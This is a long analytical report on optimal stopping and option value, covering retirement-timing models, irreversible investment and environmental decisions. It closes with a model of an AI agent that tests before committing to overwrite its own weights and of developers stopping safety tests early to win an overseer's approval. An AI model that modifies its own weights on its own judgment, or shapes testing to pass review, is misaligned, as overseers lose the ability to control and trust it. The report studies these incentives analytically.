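The test favors retiring across a range of 32.5 units of wealth, but retiring is best in only 9.2 of them. This is because the test compares retiring now with retiring almost immediately, which leaves out what the worker could do if she stayed on longer. Workers with wealth of 5 and 25 both lose a little by working today. If their investments do well, the first can retire later on much better terms, and the second will be glad she kept her job. As in Farhi and Panageas's model, they accept the small loss to keep the choice open.

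Without market risk, this gap can close. In Ashraf and Salisbury's model, a worker who is saving retires exactly when a year's wage and a year's leisure are worth the same to her, because there are no unexpected changes in her wealth to make waiting more valuable.

### What random wealth does

A threshold doesn't guarantee that anyone will reach it. Farhi and Panageas give a condition under which their worker is certain to retire eventually:

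β − r < κ²/2,

where β is her discount rate and κ is again the Sharpe ratio, not the quality of life in retirement. The condition comes from Z, the value to her of one more dollar, which has to fall to a certain level before she retires. Impatience pushes Z up over time at the rate β − r, because an impatient worker spends early and has less later. Stock returns pull its typical path down at the rate κ²/2. If the pull is stronger, Z sooner or later falls to any level, however low. If the push is stronger, Z may drift upwards for good, and she may never retire.

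Both of Gang and colleagues' examples fail the condition, because the discount rate exceeds the interest rate by 0.04 and half the squared Sharpe ratio is only 0.02. The chance of ever reaching a threshold from below is then Z at the threshold divided by Z today. In the first example, a worker with no savings has about a 24 percent chance of ever reaching 120.02. In the second, she has about a 65 percent chance of ever reaching 10.98, whereas a worker who starts above 20.20 is certain to fall to 20.20 eventually. These probabilities are calculated from the paper's formulas and, like the model, don't account for death.

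A worker may never retire, either by choice or for lack of luck. In the first example, everyone below the threshold follows the same policy, and most of those who start with nothing never retire. An observer who saw only when people retired might wrongly conclude that these workers had never wanted to.

The condition also helps explain the split in Ashraf and Salisbury's model, though this is an inference. Without stocks, the right-hand side is zero. The left-hand side is positive at every age because the discount rate includes the hazard rate of death, so the condition fails. With a Sharpe ratio of 0.3, the right-hand side would be 4.5 percent, and the hazard rate under Ashraf and Salisbury's mortality curve stays below that until about age 81. Access to the stock market might therefore give many of the workers who plan never to retire a reason to try. The comparison is rough because Farhi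 and Panageas assume a constant hazard rate and let the worker borrow.

Random wealth should also remove the tie. At the indifference curve, an extra dollar is worth more to the worker than the dollar she already has, because it would tip her into saving for retirement. A small fair bet would therefore raise her expected well-being. She would save if she won and give up on retirement if she lost. A worker who can buy stocks can make such bets, and she would keep making them until the advantage was gone. This fits with what Gang and colleagues prove about their own model, in which each extra dollar is always worth less than the one before, so no such kink can exist. A different tie can still occur in that model if the parameters are exactly right. The range of wealth in which retirement is worthwhile then shrinks to a single point, at which retiring and working forever are equally good.

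Random shocks that nobody chooses have a similar effect in the lake. Koutsimpela and Loulakis show that these shocks make the value function smooth, so the manager has one best policy at every concentration. The shocks also move the lake back and forth between the clear and murky states. *Optimal control, viscosity approximation and Arrhenius Law for the shallow lake problem* (2024) extends the Arrhenius law from chemistry to problems with Skiba points, showing that such crossings become exponentially rarer as the noise weakens. A lake with little noise can therefore stay near one state for so long that its starting point appears to have determined the outcome.

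By analogy, a worker whose savings fluctuate could switch between saving for retirement and giving up on it, perhaps several times in her career, but unlike the lake, she can retire only once.

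## What moves the retirement threshold, and do people follow it?

In the worked example built on Farhi and Panageas's model, the worker retires when her savings reach 28.8 years of income. The example assumes that she can work for as long as she likes, her risk of dying never changes, she can borrow against future wages, she knows the average return on stocks, and she can never return to work after retiring. Few real workers fit these assumptions. Most of the changes to them discussed below lower the threshold, some by a great deal. The figures for how these changes affect the example are new calculations, not published results.

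### A compulsory retirement date

Suppose the worker must retire at 65 if she hasn't already. *Optimal Consumption and Portfolio Selection with Early Retirement Option* proves that her threshold falls in the run-up to that date. In Farhi and Panageas's calculations, which use an approximation from option pricing, it is already falling at age 30. Near her threshold, the worker stays in a job she would otherwise leave, because the job protects her against a market crash. That protection ends on the compulsory date, so it is worth less each year. Just before the date it is worth nothing, and she should leave as soon as a day's leisure is worth more to her than a day's wage.

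The same approximation gives these thresholds for the example, in years of income:

| Sharpe ratio | No compulsory date | 20 years before | 10 years before | Just before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 27 | 23 | 22 | 19 |
| 0.3 | 29 | 22 | 21 | 17 |
| 0.4 | 30 | 21 | 19 | 14 |

The two middle columns could be out by a few percent. The first and last are exact apart from rounding.

In the table, better investments raise the threshold when there is no compulsory retirement date, because waiting is worth more. They lower it when the date is 20 years away or less, because a retiree can fund the same spending from smaller savings and there is too little time for the extra value of waiting to outweigh that. Ferrari and Zhu (2026), in *Optimal Retirement Choice under Age-Dependent Force of Mortality*, also find that better stock returns lower the threshold of a worker with ten years to go. They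 attribute this partly to their assumption that wages move with the stock market, but the table suggests that a deadline is enough to produce it.

(A compulsory date forces the worker to take the step, whereas a rival who closes an AI developer's window takes the opportunity away.)

### Death rates that rise with age

Older workers in Ashraf and Salisbury's model needed less wealth to retire, because they had fewer years to pay for. A version in Rust (2016), *Econ 611 Solutions to Problem set 5*, a set of course notes, is simple enough to show this in one line. Well-being is the logarithm of spending, minus a fixed amount d for each period of work. A worker with savings w can earn one more wage y, which arrives at the end of the period. If a dollar saved grows to G dollars over a period, the wage is worth y/G today and raises her spending by the same percentage in every remaining period.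 She should retire when the total gain no longer covers d:

(1 + δ + δ² + …) × ln(1 + y/(Gw)) = d.

Here δ is the discount factor, and the sum has one term for each period she has left, including the current one. With no interest, no discounting and d = 1, the threshold is 2.5 years of income with three periods left and 1.5 with two. It falls because an extra wage benefits her less when she has fewer periods left to spend it in.

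Ferrari and Zhu model a worker who can invest in stocks, whose wage fluctuates, and who must retire by 65. At 55, she has a 0.4 percent chance of dying in the coming year, and that chance doubles roughly every seven years. She should retire once her savings reach 24.17 times her current wage. When she retires, her spending drops by 37 percent and the share of her savings in stocks falls from 52 to 33 percent. The threshold would be lower if her death rate started at the same level but rose faster.

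Ferrari and Zhu report that a more risk-averse worker retires with less wealth, while Farhi and Panageas report that she needs more. The disagreement seems to come from what each pair holds fixed. Farhi and Panageas assume that spending drops by the same fraction at retirement however risk-averse the worker is. Ferrari and Zhu assume that each dollar goes twice as far in retirement, which makes a more risk-averse worker cut her spending by more. In the worked example, increasing risk aversion (γ) from 2 to 4 raises the threshold from 25 to 30 years of income under the first assumption and lowers it from 61 to 44 under the second. So neither result holds in general.

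### Limits on borrowing

Dybvig and Liu (2010), in *Lifetime consumption and investment*, found that a worker who can't borrow against future wages has a lower retirement threshold. After a crash, her job still pays a monthly wage, but she can't draw on later wages when she needs them most. This makes the job worth less to her, so she retires sooner.

Farhi and Panageas prove that a ban on borrowing lowers the threshold, but they describe the effect as negligible. In the worked example, the ban lowers the threshold by about a tenth, from 28.8 to 26.0 years of income. That is small compared with the effect of a deadline, but hard to call negligible.

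A limit on what retirees can borrow works the other way. In the model of Gang and colleagues, a worker can borrow up to the full present value of her future wages, whereas a retiree can borrow only a fraction of the present value of her pension. Retiring therefore costs her some access to credit as well as her wage. When they raise that fraction in their example, workers retire with less wealth. (The upper end of the range in which retiring is best also moves down.)

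Bo, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimal Consumption and Retirement Time under Shortfall Risk Measure*, get a similar pair of results for an investor who dislikes falling behind a benchmark, such as a market index or a pension target. Making shortfalls more painful during her working years leads her to retire earlier, while making them more painful in retirement leads her to retire later.

### Returns that the worker has to learn about

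Nobody knows the true average return on stocks. *Optimal Retirement Under Partial Information* (2022) models a worker who has to estimate it from past prices, including a case where the average switches between regimes. Her wealth alone no longer determines whether she should retire, because two workers with the same savings can hold different beliefs about what those savings will earn.

Learning could raise or lower the threshold. Suppose the worker revised her estimate of the Sharpe ratio from 0.2 to 0.4 and treated the new figure as certain. By the table above, her threshold would rise from 27 to 30 years of income if she had no compulsory retirement date, but fall from 22 to 19 if she had ten years left before one.

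Those figures leave out that she expects to revise her estimate again. If prices fell, her savings would shrink and she would also expect them to earn less. That makes her job more valuable as insurance, so she probably has some extra reason to wait. This last step is an inference, and the effect could well be small.

### A costly way back

Rust's notes also cover a retiree who can pay a cost to return to work. This creates two wealth thresholds. A worker retires when her wealth rises to the upper one, and a retiree returns to work when her wealth falls to the lower one. Between them, workers keep working and retirees stay retired, because it makes no sense to pay to return and then retire again soon afterwards. If returning is free, the thresholds merge, and if the cost is high enough, retirement becomes final again.

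Rust gives no numbers for this case. The thresholds below come from the worked example, with the cost treated as a single payment on returning.

| Cost of returning | Retires when wealth rises to | Returns when wealth falls to |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| One year's income | 10.3 | −4.4 |
| Five years' income | 18.2 | −5.5 |
| Return impossible | 28.8 | Never |

Wealth is again measured in years of income. The negative figures are debts, which the retiree can run up in this model because she could always earn wages to repay them. A real retiree would usually have to go back to work by the time her savings ran out.

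Finality raises the threshold more than any other assumption in the example. Even if the worker could return to work only at the cost of a full year's income, she would retire with little more than a third of the savings she needs when she can never return. It therefore matters a lot whether real retirements are final.

### How final is retirement?

Most of the evidence comes from the Health and Retirement Study, a survey of Americans over 50 conducted every two years since 1992. Maestas (2010), in *Back to Work*, used it to follow 1,092 people for at least six years after they first retired. Among people who called themselves retired, she counted those with no paid work as fully retired and those working part-time as partly retired.

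About 52 percent stopped work completely and stayed out. Another 26 percent later reversed course: 13 percent went from full retirement to part-time work, 6 percent from full retirement to full-time work, and 7 percent from partial retirement to full-time work. The rest retired partially at first, then either stayed partially retired or stopped completely. Counting everyone without paid work as retired, including the unemployed, raises the share who reversed course to almost 40 percent.

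Jacobs and Piyapromdee (2025), in *Labor Force Transitions at Older Ages*, used data from the same survey up to 2018. They counted anyone who left paid work for at least a year and later came back, except people who had left because of a severe disability. Among 9,076 respondents, 35.8 percent of men and 34.0 percent of women left and returned in this way. These figures are higher than Maestas's main estimate, probably because the study followed people for longer, about 22 years on average, and did not require them to call themselves retired.

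So retirement is final for many people, but somewhere between a quarter and two-fifths reverse it, often at a loss because they return to less than they left. Among Maestas's returners from full retirement, twice as many took part-time work as full-time jobs.

Studies appear to disagree about how often people retire in one step. Fan (2015), in *Retiring Cold Turkey*, found that over 80 percent of white men in three American surveys went straight from full-time work to none, while in Maestas's data 29 percent of retirees moved into partial retirement first. However, the samples and definitions differ. Fan studied the last job before complete retirement, so a man who retired, returned full-time and retired again would still count as having stopped abruptly.

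Fan's results support treating retirement as all-or-nothing, though perhaps not for the usual reason. Economists often assume that working at all takes a fixed amount of time beyond the hours worked, such as commuting, but other researchers needed to set this at four hours a day or more to explain such sudden exits. Fan argues that people build up a habit of working, which makes each further year easier, and that the best way to break the habit is all at once. When he accounts for this habit, his estimate of the fixed time falls to 157 hours a year, close to actual commuting time.

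### Why people go back

These retirees mostly don't fit Rust's two-threshold rule, under which they would return to work after their savings had fallen. Of the people Maestas saw go back to work, 82 percent had said before retiring that they expected to work in retirement. She found little evidence that financial shocks caused the rest to return. Some of them had apparently enjoyed retirement less than they had hoped.

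Jacobs and Piyapromdee compared retirees who went back to work with those who stayed retired. They found that the two groups had similar education, health and earnings, and similar average wealth at most ages. The groups differed in how stressful they found their jobs and in genetic scores associated with anxiety and sensitivity to stress.

Jacobs and Piyapromdee then built a model in which stress builds up at work and fades during time away, so a person can leave exhausted and return once she has recovered. The model accounts for over two-thirds of the returns to work, which changes in health or wealth alone could not explain. They fitted it to the same survey, so the match is weaker evidence than a successful prediction. But the model is consistent with what Maestas's respondents said in advance about their own plans.

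The wealth-threshold models can accommodate a return to work, but their explanation for it is wrong. They assume that a worker has a fixed taste for leisure and decides based on her savings, whereas many real workers seem to decide based on how tired they are.

### Is the timing chosen?

*The Welfare Cost of Retirement Uncertainty* (Caliendo, Casanova and colleagues, 2016) compares when people in their early fifties expected to retire with when they actually did, using a survey that followed them for up to 20 years. The gap between the two dates had a standard deviation of 4.28 to 6.92 years, depending on the sample. The researchers tried to err on the side of underestimating the uncertainty, and people in their twenties presumably know even less about when they will retire.

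Survey answers suggest that most retirees chose to stop working, so a wide gap need not mean that events pushed them out before they were ready. Caliendo and colleagues report that fewer than 30 percent of retirees named poor health or disability, an unexpected change in wages, or the loss of a job as the reason. Most had come to want more leisure. This is choice in a broad sense, since a spouse's death or a new grandchild may have led them to want it, but they could have kept working and decided not to.

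People can miss a planned retirement date even if they planned well. A worker who follows a wealth threshold perfectly still can't know in advance when she will reach it. In the worked example with no compulsory date, someone who is on average ten years from her threshold has a retirement date with a standard deviation of 21 years, because most such workers get there sooner and a few unlucky ones take decades. The spread would be smaller with a compulsory date, which would cut off the longest waits, and for most people, who hold fewer stocks than the worker in the example. Even so, market risk could easily produce misses as large as the ones in the survey. It may not have caused them, though, since many people said that their wish for leisure had changed.

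In the model that Caliendo and colleagues built around these figures, a person would give up 2.6 to 5.7 percent of lifetime spending to insure fully against uncertainty about her retirement date, and 1.9 to 4.0 percent just to learn the date at age 23. If she learns it at 50, most of the loss remains, because she has already saved too much or too little for decades. The model imposes the date on her, but this shouldn't exaggerate the cost, because the researchers set the spread of dates from what people actually did, which already reflects any decision to work longer after a setback.

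### Do savings move the date?

In the models with a single wealth threshold, someone who becomes richer should retire sooner. The exception is the case Gang and colleagues describe in which retirement makes life worse, so a worker who is already rich retires only if her wealth falls. The cleanest test would be a random windfall, like a lottery prize. Changes in house prices come fairly close, because they make owners richer or poorer without changing renters' savings. In the Health and Retirement Study, homeowners were less likely to retire when house prices fell, but renters were not. This difference makes it less likely that a weak local economy was changing everyone's plans, though owners and renters differ in other ways too.

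Maestas found something similar among people who had expected to work in retirement but did not, who far outnumbered those who went back to work unexpectedly. Good news about their finances around the time they retired and bad news about their health both seem to have contributed.

There is less evidence that stock-market gains lead people to retire early. Bo and colleagues write that voluntary early retirement increased dramatically because of the boom between 1995 and 2000, but their source is Farhi and Panageas, who describe their own paper as theoretical.

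The best available estimate of the size of the response comes from a simulation using Fan's estimated model. In it, a 20 percent cut in Social Security benefits makes people who retire abruptly work eight months longer. People who wind down gradually delay retirement by only one month and make up the difference by working longer hours each year. The single-threshold models also predict later retirement, but eight months is a modest response to losing a fifth of one's public pension.

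### Do people look ahead?

Option value matters only to someone who thinks about later choices. Workers seem to do this, at least for things they can foresee. Maestas could predict who would return to work almost as well using only information from before they retired as using information from both before and after. Many of her retirees had planned to retire and later return to work, a plan that a model with a single irreversible step can't represent.

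Pension rules give people another reason to look ahead. For example, the pension of Stock and Wise's salesman jumps if he stays until 55.

However, Stock and Wise's version of option value is narrower than Pindyck's, because the salesman judges every later retirement date by what he knows today. Under the same rule, Pindyck's firm would compare the $300 it gains by building now with the $273 it gains by committing today to build next year. It would build now, although waiting to see next year's price is worth $386. The salesman repeats his comparison every year, but he never counts the value of being able to respond to later news.

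A model like theirs could therefore fit the data well even if workers put no value on flexibility. There is good evidence that people plan for later options they can already see, but these studies offer much less evidence that uncertainty about the future alone leads them to save the extra amount the threshold models call for.

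## When does irreversibility justify waiting, and when does it not?

In the retirement models, a worker who waits finds out how stocks perform without having to do anything, and her job is still there once she knows. The wider theory of irreversible choices shows how much the case for waiting depends on conditions like these.

### Quasi-option value

The theory began with decisions about land use. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied whether to develop a natural area when nobody yet knows what it will be worth intact. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road that would destroy public forests around Paris. Both found that a planner who replaces uncertain future benefits with their averages will take too many irreversible steps, even if she doesn't mind risk.

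Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the simplest version. A planner can develop or preserve a piece of land in each of two periods. If she develops it in the first, it stays developed in the second. Before the second period, she learns what the land would be worth in that period, which is D if developed and P if preserved.

If she preserves the land now and decides later, she can expect E[max(D, P)] from the second period, the average value of whichever use turns out better. If she had to settle the second period's use today, she could expect only max(E[D], E[P]), the better of the two averages. The quasi-option value is the difference:

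E[max(D, P)] − max(E[D], E[P]).

It measures what the coming information is worth to a planner who has not yet developed the land. Once she has developed it, the information is useless to her. It is never negative, because choosing after seeing the values can't do worse on average than choosing before. Fisher remarks that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, have used the averages anyway.

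Fisher also argues that quasi-option value is the same thing as the option value in *Investment Under Uncertainty*, the 1994 book in which Dixit and Pindyck set out the theory for business investment. In Pindyck's widget factory, however, the two differ by the $27 cost of delay. The quasi-option value is the gain of about $114 from avoiding a bad investment, and the option value is the $86 that remains. (Fisher's algebra cancels terms that match only when deferring would be best even without learning.)

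Irreversibility is also a matter of degree. If the firm could sell its $800 factory next year for more than $740, it should build today and sell if the price falls. This calculation is new, as are those for the other variations on the factory below.

### The investment rule

Pindyck's firm gets all its news on one date. In McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, a paper that appeared in its journal version in 1986, the news never stops. A firm can pay a fixed cost C at any time for a project whose benefits are worth B today. B grows at an average rate α with volatility σ, and the firm discounts the future at rate ρ. The firm should invest when B reaches

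B* = C × ε/(ε − 1),

where ε = ½ − α/σ² + √[(α/σ² − ½)² + 2ρ/σ²].

This result follows from the two conditions in the retirement model. Before the firm invests, the option is worth A × B^ε for some constant A. Value matching requires A × B*^ε = B* − C. Smooth pasting requires the slopes to match, so εA × B*^(ε−1) = 1. Dividing the first equation by the second gives B*/ε = B* − C, which rearranges to the rule.

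Suppose the discount rate is 2 percent, benefits have no trend, and their volatility is about 14 percent a year, so that σ² = 0.02. Then ε is 2, and the firm should wait until the benefits are twice the cost, whereas under a static rule it would invest as soon as they exceeded the cost. In the retirement example, the worker's threshold exceeded the static one by 30 percent, which is the same kind of markup. If benefits tend to shrink by 5 percent a year, the firm loses more by waiting, and the threshold falls to about 1.2 times the cost.

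Waiting for benefits to double can take a very long time. McDonald and Siegel note that with enough volatility and too little growth, the benefits may never reach the threshold. In the example with no trend, a firm whose benefits start out equal to the cost has an even chance of never investing. If it does invest, it waits 69 years on average. The formula can imply such waits because it is based on the assumption that the opportunity lasts forever.

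### When no useful news arrives

The OECD lists three requirements for quasi-option value: uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn more. The new information must also be able to change the decision. If the widget price could move only to $125 or $75, the factory would be worth at least $825, so the firm would build at either price. Waiting would cost it $27 and gain it nothing, even though the investment would still be irreversible and the price uncertain.

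Sometimes the only way to learn about a risk is to take it. *A Class of Singular Control Problems with Tipping Points* (Décamps, Gensbittel and colleagues, 2026) models someone drawing on a natural resource that will suffer irreversible damage if reserves fall below an unknown level. She can learn more about where that level is only by letting reserves fall below their previous low. Likewise, an AI model's flaws may show up only once people use it.

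In one version of the problem, no best policy exists because the decision-maker can always do better by searching for the tipping point faster. She would like to cut reserves to a certain level all at once, if that didn't cross the tipping point, but she doesn't know where it is.

Waiting also serves no purpose if the damage is already done. In *Acting in the Darkness*, Guillouet and Martimort (2026) study a decision-maker whose activity adds to a stock of pollution. Once the stock passes an unknown tipping point, a catastrophe becomes possible, but she can't observe the crossing. Each year without a catastrophe is evidence that she hasn't crossed it, which gives her more reason to be careful. For example, if she starts out believing there is a 50 percent chance that she has already crossed, and the hazard rate after crossing is 10 percent a year, then after ten years without a catastrophe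 her estimate falls to 27 percent.

When the pollution stock nears the highest level at which the tipping point could lie, the decision-maker becomes almost certain that she has already passed it. She then pollutes nearly as much as if the future didn't matter, because irreversibility gives her a reason to hold back only while she might still avoid the tipping point.

### When waiting is irreversible too

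McDonald and Siegel allow for a constant hazard rate at which the project suddenly becomes worthless, for instance because a rival brings out a better product. They show that the firm should simply add this hazard rate to its discount rate. With the other numbers as before, the effects are large:

| Hazard rate of losing the opportunity, per year | Invest when benefits reach | Value of the option when benefits equal cost | Chance of ever investing, starting from there |
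|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 times cost | 25% of cost | 50% |
| 4% | 1.50 times cost | 15% of cost | 35% |
| 10% | 1.33 times cost | 11% of cost | 34% |
| 18% | 1.25 times cost | 8% of cost | 34% |

Under McDonald and Siegel's formulas, even a modest hazard rate removes half of the markup. The firm lowers its threshold in response, but still loses the opportunity more often than it uses it.

In other cases, both acting and waiting do permanent damage. The OECD points out that both the costs and the benefits of a policy can be irreversible. Costs are irreversible when, for example, money goes into equipment that has only one use.

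Suppose waste from a factory may be harming a lake. Filters cost $10 million and have no resale value. Without them, the total damage will be either $30 million or nothing, with equal probability, and a year's study would show which. If the owner waits for the study, she pays for filters only half the time, which saves $5 million on average. But if the waste does prove harmful, the lake will have suffered a year's damage that nobody can repair. Ignoring interest, she should fit the filters now if more than a third of the damage would happen during that year. Either choice closes off an option, so she can't decide just by trying to keep her options open.

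### When the prospect of learning favours doing more now

Arrow, Fisher and Henry's result holds when the choice is all or nothing, as with retirement, or when benefits rise linearly with the size of the step. *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (Epstein, 1980) covers the case where the decision-maker can choose how big a step to take. Epstein's theorem, as stated in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002), depends on how the value of making the first step slightly bigger varies with her later beliefs. Better information makes the best first step smaller, or leaves it unchanged, if the graph of this value is concave (bends downwards), and larger or unchanged if it is convex (bends upwards).

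Better information spreads out the beliefs a decision-maker might end up with. Someone who expects a clear answer will end up fairly sure one way or the other. This spread raises the average of a convex function of those beliefs and lowers the average of a concave one.

In Epstein's example, a firm buys machines now and hires workers later. As a numerical illustration, suppose output rises with the fourth root of the machines and the square root of the workers, and the product will sell for $150 or $50 with equal probability. The firm can't resell its machines. If it will learn the price before hiring, it should buy 56 percent more machines than if it had to hire without knowing. When the price is high, it can hire many workers, and the extra machines make each of them more productive. The prospect of learning therefore leads the firm to make a larger irreversible purchase.

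Narain and colleagues argue that such cases don't break the rule. They define the irreversibility effect as a move towards whichever first step leaves the most freedom later, which for this firm can mean owning more machines. They regard two remaining exceptions as special and probably unimportant in practice. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* also finds that the effect holds more widely than economists had thought, but that it fails for people who are very reluctant to shift spending between periods.

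The new definition is reasonable, but it changes the advice to "keep the most freedom". People who cite option value usually mean "commit to less", which is not the same. As a practical example, Guillouet and Martimort note that expecting better information can sometimes increase pollution today.

### Deciding without a trusted probability model

So far the decision-maker has known the odds. Economists call it ambiguity when she has several plausible models and doesn't know which to trust. Auster and Kellner (2023), in *Timing decisions under model uncertainty*, assume that she judges each plan by the model that makes it look worst. She wants to act as late as possible, but before an unknown deadline. Their example is a start-up that improves its product while a rival may be about to launch first.

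Suppose, using numbers that are not from the paper, that launching today is worth 10 and the value rises by 1 a month. If the rival launches first, the founder gets nothing. One expert estimates the hazard rate, the risk of this happening, at 5 percent a month, and another estimates it at 4 percent. The best time to launch is when the value's monthly percentage growth has fallen to the hazard rate, which is month 10 by the first expert's estimate and month 15 by the second's. A founder who gave the two estimates equal weight would launch after about 12.4 months.

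A founder who plans for the worst case launches in month 10. The experts agree on what launching today is worth and disagree only about the danger of waiting, so the worst case is always the higher hazard rate. Auster and Kellner prove more generally that if she is uncertain only about how much time is left, she acts as soon as acting is optimal under any one of her models.

A founder can end up launching sooner than she planned. Suppose two experts agree on a rival's average arrival date, but one is much less certain. At the start, the uncertain expert gives the higher chance that the rival will arrive early, and the best compromise may be to launch fairly late. If no rival has appeared as the average date approaches, the confident expert now gives the higher chance that one will arrive soon, so the founder launches at once, before the date she originally chose.

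Suppose the second expert in the first pair also thinks the launch is worth 0.5 less at every date. The founder still initially plans to launch in month 10. But when month 10 arrives, the worst case for launching immediately is the second expert's low valuation, and this expert also thinks waiting is fairly safe, so the founder waits. She keeps waiting until halfway through month 16, when the second expert would launch too.

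A founder who foresees this will launch after about 13 months. At that point she would like to wait a little longer, but she knows that if she did, she would end up waiting too long. Auster and Kellner show that as the disagreement about the payoff shrinks to zero, a forward-looking founder's launch date approaches the earliest date that any model recommends. A short-sighted founder's date does not, and in the example it approaches month 15.

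The founder might also discard models that fit her experience badly. Each month without a rival counts most heavily against the expert who expected one early, and if she drops that expert's model, she loses her reason to hurry. When only the time left is in doubt, discarding models more readily makes a short-sighted founder wait at least as long as she otherwise would. When the payoff is in doubt too, it can make a forward-looking founder launch earlier, because she can no longer rely on herself to stop waiting later.

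Miao and Wang (2004), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Option Exercise*, likewise conclude that ambiguity can speed up or delay a commitment, depending on whether it mostly affects the payoff from continuing or from stopping. They find that the static rule can be best for an investor facing extreme ambiguity. The assumption that people judge everything by the worst case is strong, and probably few do so consistently. Still, these results undermine the common idea that someone who distrusts her models should always wait longer.

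### Will the option survive, and will anyone use it well?

The case for waiting depends on whether the step can be undone, whether the opportunity will still exist later, and what someone will do with it then. Advice to "preserve option value" often considers only the first of these. The formulas above assume that whoever decides later will make the best possible use of what she has learned.

The case for waiting weakens quickly without that assumption. Suppose the widget firm's manager might misread next year's price, building when it has fallen and holding back when it has risen. If the chance of this is above 17 percent, the firm should build now. A 10 percent chance of misreading the price and a 10 percent chance of losing the opportunity together reduce the advantage of waiting over building today from $86 to about $3.

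The $86 comes from a case with modest stakes, and a mistake may be far worse than a bad factory. But if the possible harm is large enough, the expected gain from acting is negative, and the static rule already rules out acting. Option value makes a difference when a step looks good on present evidence but later evidence might show otherwise. In those cases, the quality of the later decision matters a great deal.

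The later decision may also belong to someone else. McDonald and Siegel open their paper with a government that is considering a canal through the Everglades. If it waits, it leaves the choice to its successors, who may build the canal without looking at any of the new research. The value of waiting then depends on what they are likely to do, and could be close to zero even if the research is excellent.

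## What threshold follows for an agent that is learning whether a step is safe?

A worker deciding when to retire can watch her savings, but an AI agent deciding whether to overwrite part of its own weights has mostly test results to go on, so the natural state variable is the posterior probability that the step is safe. The model below applies the theory of waiting to that case. The model, its variations and their figures were worked out for this report, except where a source is named.

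### A step that may hide a flaw

The step is safe with probability p, in which case taking it gains G. Otherwise it has a hidden flaw, and taking it loses D. The agent can commit at any time, but only once, and it runs tests until then. The tests find a flaw, if there is one, at a rate of μ a year, and the agent then drops the step and gets nothing. The tests never flag a safe step. The agent discounts the future at rate ρ.

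As long as the tests find nothing, the agent becomes more confident. After t years, the odds that the step is safe, p/(1 − p), are e^(μt) times what they were. A plan to test for t years and then commit, unless a flaw turns up, is worth

e^(−ρt) × [pG − (1 − p)e^(−μt)D].

The bracket grows with t because fewer flaws survive the tests, while the factor in front shrinks because the gain comes later. The best moment to commit is when these two effects balance. Over a short time, testing finds a flaw with probability μ(1 − p) per year and so avoids the loss D, while delay costs ρ times what the step is worth now:

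μ(1 − p)D = ρ[pG − (1 − p)D].

Rearranging gives the rule. The agent should commit when

p/(1 − p) = (1 + μ/ρ) × D/G.

The agent would commit at odds of D/G under the static rule, so the option to wait multiplies the required odds by 1 + μ/ρ. Frick and Ishii (2024), in *Innovation adoption by forward-looking social learners*, derive a special case for a consumer deciding whether to make an irreversible choice to adopt something new, such as a type of elective surgery. In their model a good product is worth 1 and a bad one is worth −1, so D/G is 1, and a lone consumer who can adopt at any time adopts at odds of 1 + μ/ρ.

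Suppose the step gains 1 if safe and loses 10 if not, the discount rate is 10 percent, and the tests find flaws at a rate of 0.5 a year. The static rule requires odds of 10 to 1 that the step is safe, or a probability of 0.909. The best rule requires 60 to 1, or 0.984. An agent that starts at 0.9 should test for up to 3.8 years. If there is a flaw, the agent has an 85 percent chance of finding it in that time.

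If the probability that the step is safe is 0.9, committing at once is worth −0.1, so an agent following the static rule already wouldn't commit. At 0.95, committing at once is worth 0.45, so that agent would commit, even though testing first is worth 0.63.

Relaxing some of the assumptions changes the threshold only slightly. An agent that finds a flaw would often repair it and try again. If that second chance were worth 0.5, the threshold would rise only from 0.9836 to 0.9843, because avoiding a loss of 10 is already most of the reason to test. The agent may also be unable to commit whenever it likes. In Frick and Ishii's model, consumers get chances to adopt at random times. An extension of their formula gives a threshold of 0.976 for an agent that gets one chance a year on average. The threshold is lower because passing up one chance means waiting for the next.

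Being able to undo the step matters much more. *Decision Making under Costly Sequential Information Acquisition* (2024) compares reversible and irreversible choices when conclusive news arrives at random. The reversible problem has the same form, except that the bad outcome is less bad. If a way to restore the old weights cut the loss from 10 to 2, the agent would need a posterior of only 0.923, and starting from 0.9 it would test for seven months.

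### Who wants the step to go ahead?

The gap between 0.909 and 0.984 matters if the people running the tests want a particular answer. *Designing persuasive experiments* (Adusumilli and Vemulapati, 2026) studies drug companies that design trials to win approval. With no limits on the design, a company would end the trial as soon as the regulator was barely willing to approve.

In the example, a developer that starts with a prior of 0.9 and wants to release would stop testing after two and a half months, when the posterior reaches 0.909. An overseer who follows the static rule would approve. But if the overseer bears the losses, releasing at that point is worth nothing to them on average, while testing for up to 3.8 years would have been worth an average of 0.51. The overseer therefore has a reason to announce the higher threshold in advance.

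Drug regulators already use thresholds of this kind. Adusumilli and Vemulapati report that the Pfizer-BioNTech Covid vaccine won authorization because the posterior probability that its efficacy exceeded 30 percent was above 99.5 percent. They add that nobody has a clear way to choose such figures. In principle, the formula gives one. If testing multiplies the required odds by six, as in the example, a threshold of 99.5 percent fits a step whose possible harm is about 33 times its possible gain. For an AI system, though, D and μ would be rough guesses.

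### Testing that costs money

With free tests, the agent never gives up on a step before it finds a flaw, however doubtful the step looks. Suppose instead that testing costs 0.05 a year. The balance at the upper threshold then includes the cost:

μ(1 − p)D = ρ[pG − (1 − p)D] + c.

With c = 0.05, the threshold falls from 0.984 to 0.975. A second, lower threshold appears at about 0.48, where the best testing plan has zero value. The agent should give up at once below 0.48, test between 0.48 and 0.975, and commit above 0.975.

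This is the opposite of the second example from Gang and colleagues, where the worker retires in a middle range of wealth and keeps working above and below it.

The two thresholds resemble those in Wald's (1945) *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, which introduced a test for choosing between two hypotheses while data are still coming in. After each observation, the statistician calculates the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the results so far would be if the step were safe than if it were flawed. She stops when this ratio leaves a fixed range. If she will accept a chance α of clearing a flawed step and a chance β of rejecting a safe one, she clears the step when the ratio reaches (1 − β)/α and rejects it when the ratio falls to β/(1 − α).

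Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average, as long as the observations are independent of each other given the truth. *TRACE* (2026) applies the result to AI agents that exchange arguments before committing to a decision. It also lets the agents defer when they can't resolve missing evidence or an unclear question with what they have.

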